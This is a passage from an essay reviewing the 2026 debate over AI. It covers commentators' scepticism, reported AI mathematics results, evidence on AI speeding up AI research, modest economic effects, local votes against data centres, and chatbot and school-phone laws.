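Shaming people may not work well either. Three days before the editorial appeared, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quoted the technologist Anil Dash, who agreed with the substance of almost every common criticism of AI but wrote that condescending rants had done nothing to slow its adoption. AI apps were near the top of almost every app store because people chose to download them. This counts against shaming the general public, but a magazine can still decide what it prints regardless of which apps are popular.

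### Predicting the next word

In early 2026, The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* attacked a June 2025 *Atlantic* essay by Tyler Austin Harper, who said that language models write by guessing the next word and will never understand anything. The magazine called this "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for statements that are seldom strictly false but mislead educated readers.

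Its explanation starts with a base model, which developers train only to continue text. When asked who was president in 1880, the old base model GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented history, because questions in ordinary text often aren't followed by answers. Developers then train a model to follow instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, to favour accurate and acceptable answers. A finished chatbot can produce unlikely words on request.

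GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the demonstration makes the later training look more important than it is. A reader also objected that a finished model still produces text by predicting one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and that training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, but no one can infer from it how good the predictions can become, and Harper had promoted his essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI would soon transform employment. The article's account of Claude Code is more relevant to that claim. The coding agent changed a video game, read an error message after a crash and fixed the fault while its user did other work.

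*The Argument* also suggested that journalists scorn AI because they write unusually well, while programmers take it more seriously because they have seen it do things they know are hard. Opinion doesn't divide so neatly by profession. In June 2025, Willison had linked, in a post of the same name, to Thomas Ptacek's essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. Ptacek, a programmer, was exasperated by brilliant friends who thought AI was a fad.

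On 23 February 2026, The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* accused cultural commentators of "incurious scepticism". It called their worries about power, jobs and the environment "fully justified", but said the commentators were poorly informed about the technology. As evidence it cited a newer essay by Mounk, who had spent a morning getting Claude to write a political theory paper. He thought the paper was good enough for a serious journal after minor revisions, though its references needed checking, but no journal had tested that judgement. The article also said the commentary was starting to improve.

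### Attention without agreement

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* made a similar charge against the left. It quoted Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, who said the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. The *n+1* editors did discuss AI, but they concentrated on its effects on reading and writing and expected its progress to stall, so they had less reason to ask what much stronger systems might do.

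Some of this disagreement comes from how broadly the term "AI" is used. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, points out that it now covers spam filters, the newest models and machines that do not exist. Karpf accepts that today's AI is real but calls the promised future "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce and never deliver. Someone who holds that view can follow current AI closely and still think talk of superintelligence deserves little space.

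The dispute over superintelligence continued in September 2026, when *Jacobin* published both sides. Richard Seymour, in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that warnings of extinction attract investment and distract from the harm AI already does. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, answered that the danger can be real even if companies exaggerate. Phillips's logic is sound, because a seller's motive is a reason to seek other evidence but does not refute the warning.

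### Washington

The charge of not paying attention to AI matters more when it is made against people who can pass laws. The American Affairs reviewer wrote in spring 2026 that the American political elite was "largely oblivious to what is actually happening". Officials in Washington often discussed AI, but treated it as another source of misinformation, like social media, or another scam, like crypto. Few considered that the prizewinning scientists who expected far more from AI might be right.

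The reviewer cites no survey of officials and names none, so this is an informed observer's impression. The reviewer's explanation is more persuasive. Governments can usually manage technologies they only half understand because they can consult outside experts and correct mistakes over time. With AI, most of the experts work at the companies, and there may be little time to correct mistakes. The reviewer also blames Silicon Valley, where engineers tend to regard policy as somebody else's job.

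Policy specialists who expected powerful AI had mostly settled on "no regrets" measures, which would be worthwhile even if progress stopped. These included increasing the energy supply, improving cybersecurity and having outsiders test models. A legislator could support all of them without deciding whether Mounk or deBoer was right. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had long urged caution about regulating too early, had begun to wonder whether they would be nearly enough if AGI was only a few years away.

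## AI progress and the public response in 2026

In April 2025 Rothman described a fast scenario and a slow one without saying which he thought was more likely. By December 2026 there was good evidence for parts of both. AI had solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations, but economists were still looking hard for signs that it had made American workers more productive.

### Mathematics from August to November

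The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every input at which the function equals zero lies on one particular line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had asked its AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it made progress on a related problem, raising the share of zeros proven to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable, since proving something about two-thirds of the zeros doesn't show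 how to deal with the rest.

Just over three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a four-page note in which he wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann ...", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026). He and Claude had also written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the result, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

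The Lean version was 17.4 million lines long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within a week. Nobody had yet written a complete explanation for human readers (Radar Digital, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*, 2026), so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before most of them could explain why.

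Earlier that autumn, an internal OpenAI model had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. It proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster behind *The Scaling Era*, changed his forecast on 13 November, a week before Alpöge's note. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, which is slightly less demanding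 than most definitions of superintelligence.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel conceded the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. But he thought this mattered less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and often value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies want to know whether a new method makes a model better or cheaper to train, and often don't need a theory of why it works. A system that can keep working on well-defined problems and is good at combining known ideas could therefore be worth more to them than to a mathematics department.

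The weak point in this comparison is that training methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer can verify a Lean proof without running any experiment, but testing a training method takes chips and time, and a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. Patel's argument, like *AI 2027*, depends on AI being good at choosing which experiments to run.

He also had more direct evidence. Evaluators from METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic had also reported that Claude "led" more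 than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions but warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

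Mowshowitz considers the finding several months ahead of *AI 2027*, which projected that the overall pace of progress would double around March 2027. That is true of the total speed, but if AI accounts for only a little over half of the increase, its own contribution is nearer 1.5 times, and the scenario looks roughly on schedule. Even that is a marked recovery, because this part of the forecast had been the furthest behind the previous winter.

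Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In the papers for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought METR's findings showed that the company already had. She noted that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She had not seen the unredacted report.

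By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reported that AI is automating some components of the work while people stay involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

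The two companies may have been in different positions, or they may have measured different things. A company can automate most of its typing while its researchers still wait for experiments to finish. Google DeepMind's own position soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The lab's situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives its developers. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but this one still makes the October finding a weak basis for reassurance.

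### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expected full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on 27 November, he gave 2040 as his median date. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, put it above 50%.

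Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about what happens if AI gets better but the supply of chips doesn't grow. Kokotajlo thought that improved AI would find more efficient ways to use the same computing power, which would produce still better AI, and so on through many rounds. Erdil thought there was too little evidence for such a long chain. Everyone agrees that AI can find some efficiencies, so a doubling at Anthropic doesn't show which of them is right. It would help to know whether the next doubling comes more or less easily than the last.

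Kokotajlo had spent 2025 moving his dates later, but he now thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Moving back and forth like this may be a proper response to evidence, but it is also a reason not to plan around any single year.

Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed on. Both thought that even at Erdil's odds, society needed a serious plan, which it did not have. This matters for Rothman because even the sceptic wanted far more preparation than he saw. Erdil, however, thought it was too early for a pause.

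### Small effects on the economy

The economic evidence was much closer to what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted. On 9 November the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effects of the accompanying stock-market boom, he estimated that GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

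These numbers are small given that spending on data centres and the equipment inside them had reached roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman counted only the spending above its earlier trend, about 1.3% of GDP, and fed it into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Most of this extra spending went on imported equipment. When a company buys a foreign-made chip, the purchase adds to investment, but statisticians subtract the import, so GDP doesn't change. Subtracting imports removes about one percentage point of the 1.3.

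Furman was measuring what companies spend on AI, which is weak evidence of how useful it is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre stays empty. He thought there were signs of a small productivity gain from AI, but called them "debatable and not large" and left them out of his estimate.

Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view from data mostly gathered by June. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that adoption was growing rapidly, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. American productivity had picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. The economists expected most of the transition to come later.

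People who use AI at work often reported the same gap. A reader called Jim, who said he used AI every day in his job, asked whether Patel had "a real job" where he did the same, because "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel accepted part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its productivity, and he thought it naive to think that a model like GPT-6 could already do all office work.

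The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its own staff by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet".

This is consistent with Patel's forecast, in which the changes start inside a few companies and reach everyone else later. So someone like Jim could pay close attention to his own work in 2026 and see little that looked like an emergency. *AI 2027* had warned of a similar problem, but attributed it to companies keeping their best models to themselves.

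### What people asked for

Rothman wanted more people outside the industry to discuss AI and say what they would not accept. Many Americans were concerned about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half said more concerned and 10% said more excited. But they were answering a pollster's question, so the survey doesn't show whether people were raising the subject themselves, which was what Rothman's complaint was about.

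By late 2026 the public was plainly speaking up about AI. In November, Remnick devoted another episode of The New Yorker Radio Hour to the subject, this time with the technology journalist Kevin Roose. The summary of *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* describes a year in which AI seemed to dominate social, economic and political debate, and people constantly discussed job losses and even human extinction. Nineteen months earlier, the show had broadcast Rothman's remarks about a public that had yet to speak up.

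The backlash against data centres reached the ballot in 2026. Charles Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, described them as boosting the economy and provoking "heated opposition". On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

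This answers Remnick's remark about helplessness much better than the phone ban that Rothman's school district was discussing, because voters refused something that some of the world's richest companies wanted. But Capital B reported that the opponents' reasons were utility bills, water use and air pollution. A town can object to all three without having a view on whether an AI should set prison sentences. It can also refuse only the use of its own land, so a company may build in the next county.

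Pope Leo XIV wrote about AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, dated 15 May 2026. He compared AI to the Tower of Babel and asked people to avoid the "Babel syndrome", which includes "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak". He also rejected the idea that a digital language could turn everything about a person into data and performance. Rothman had made a similar complaint about how technologists see schools. Leo offers values for judging AI rather than a rule that a legislature could pass as it stands.

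On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with a more technical request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, but they wanted governments to be able to slow development together if necessary, which could partly answer Hinton's objection that no country will stop while its rivals carry on. The ballot measures hardly address the fast scenario, but an agreement on pace could give people the time Rothman feared they would not have.

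### Salvaggio on the wrong conversation

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio disliked most of the year's talk about AI. He subtitled his review of the year, *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026), "the year of rogue AI that wasn't". He was relieved that Leo's encyclical treated AI as a means of concentrating power. He thought companies preparing to sell shares had raised their valuations with stories of a product so incredible that it would destroy all life on Earth.

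He especially criticized the attention given to insiders who warn of extinction. He quoted the novelist Arundhati Roy, who asked why Hinton's prophecies seemed to trouble the industry's owners less than the specific accusations of critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru. She answered that frightening predictions make the product look powerful. That may well explain why some companies tolerate such warnings, but it doesn't prove the warnings false, and neither does Richard Seymour's version of the argument in *Jacobin*.

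Salvaggio's stronger example was a piece by Kevin T. Baker about Maven, a military targeting system made by Palantir. American forces had killed almost 200 people, more than 120 of them children, in a strike on an Iranian school. Much of the coverage turned to whether Claude was to blame. Baker objected that calling the deaths an "AI error" made them sound preventable by a better algorithm, and took attention away from the bureaucracy that chose the target and from the war itself.

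This is a difficulty for anyone who asks for more discussion of AI. Weapons came first on Rothman's list of worries, and in this case people discussed AI and weapons at length but may have understood the event less well as a result. A useful discussion would have covered who approved the target, what the software contributed and whether anyone could have overruled it. Rothman's point about doctors who hesitate to contradict a machine is relevant to the last question.

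The review is less convincing as a guide to what AI can do. Salvaggio defends the original "stochastic parrots" paper and argues that people who dismiss it have mostly read it in bad faith. But he also reports that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, now says ChatGPT and Claude were never stochastic parrots. Her concern is that these systems learn from descriptions of experiences they have not had, so a chatbot can write about loving camping without ever having gone. One can accept this and still expect AI to prove theorems, since a proof does not depend on that kind of experience.

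### Chatbots, phones and classrooms

Rothman had suggested to Remnick that a law could stop computers that pretend to be adults from preying on children. California soon passed a similar law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a social relationship with the user. Their operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with users who talk about suicide.

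Further protections apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it isn't a person and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the child to engage in sexual conduct. Families can sue over violations that injure them. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because children lie about their age online and a company that doesn't ask may not find out.

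Rules on replacing teachers were narrower. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred its community colleges from using AI instead of a staff member as the only source of instruction. Rothman wanted parents and teachers to defend this principle for children, but the law covers colleges, whose students are mostly adults. It also allows a school to keep its teachers and still have students learn on screens.

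Legislators had gone furthest in restricting phones. Many states acted, including New York, which from September 2025 required public schools to restrict pupils' smartphone use for the whole school day. New York's rule took effect eighteen years after the first iPhone went on sale, while California passed its chatbot law less than three years after ChatGPT's release.
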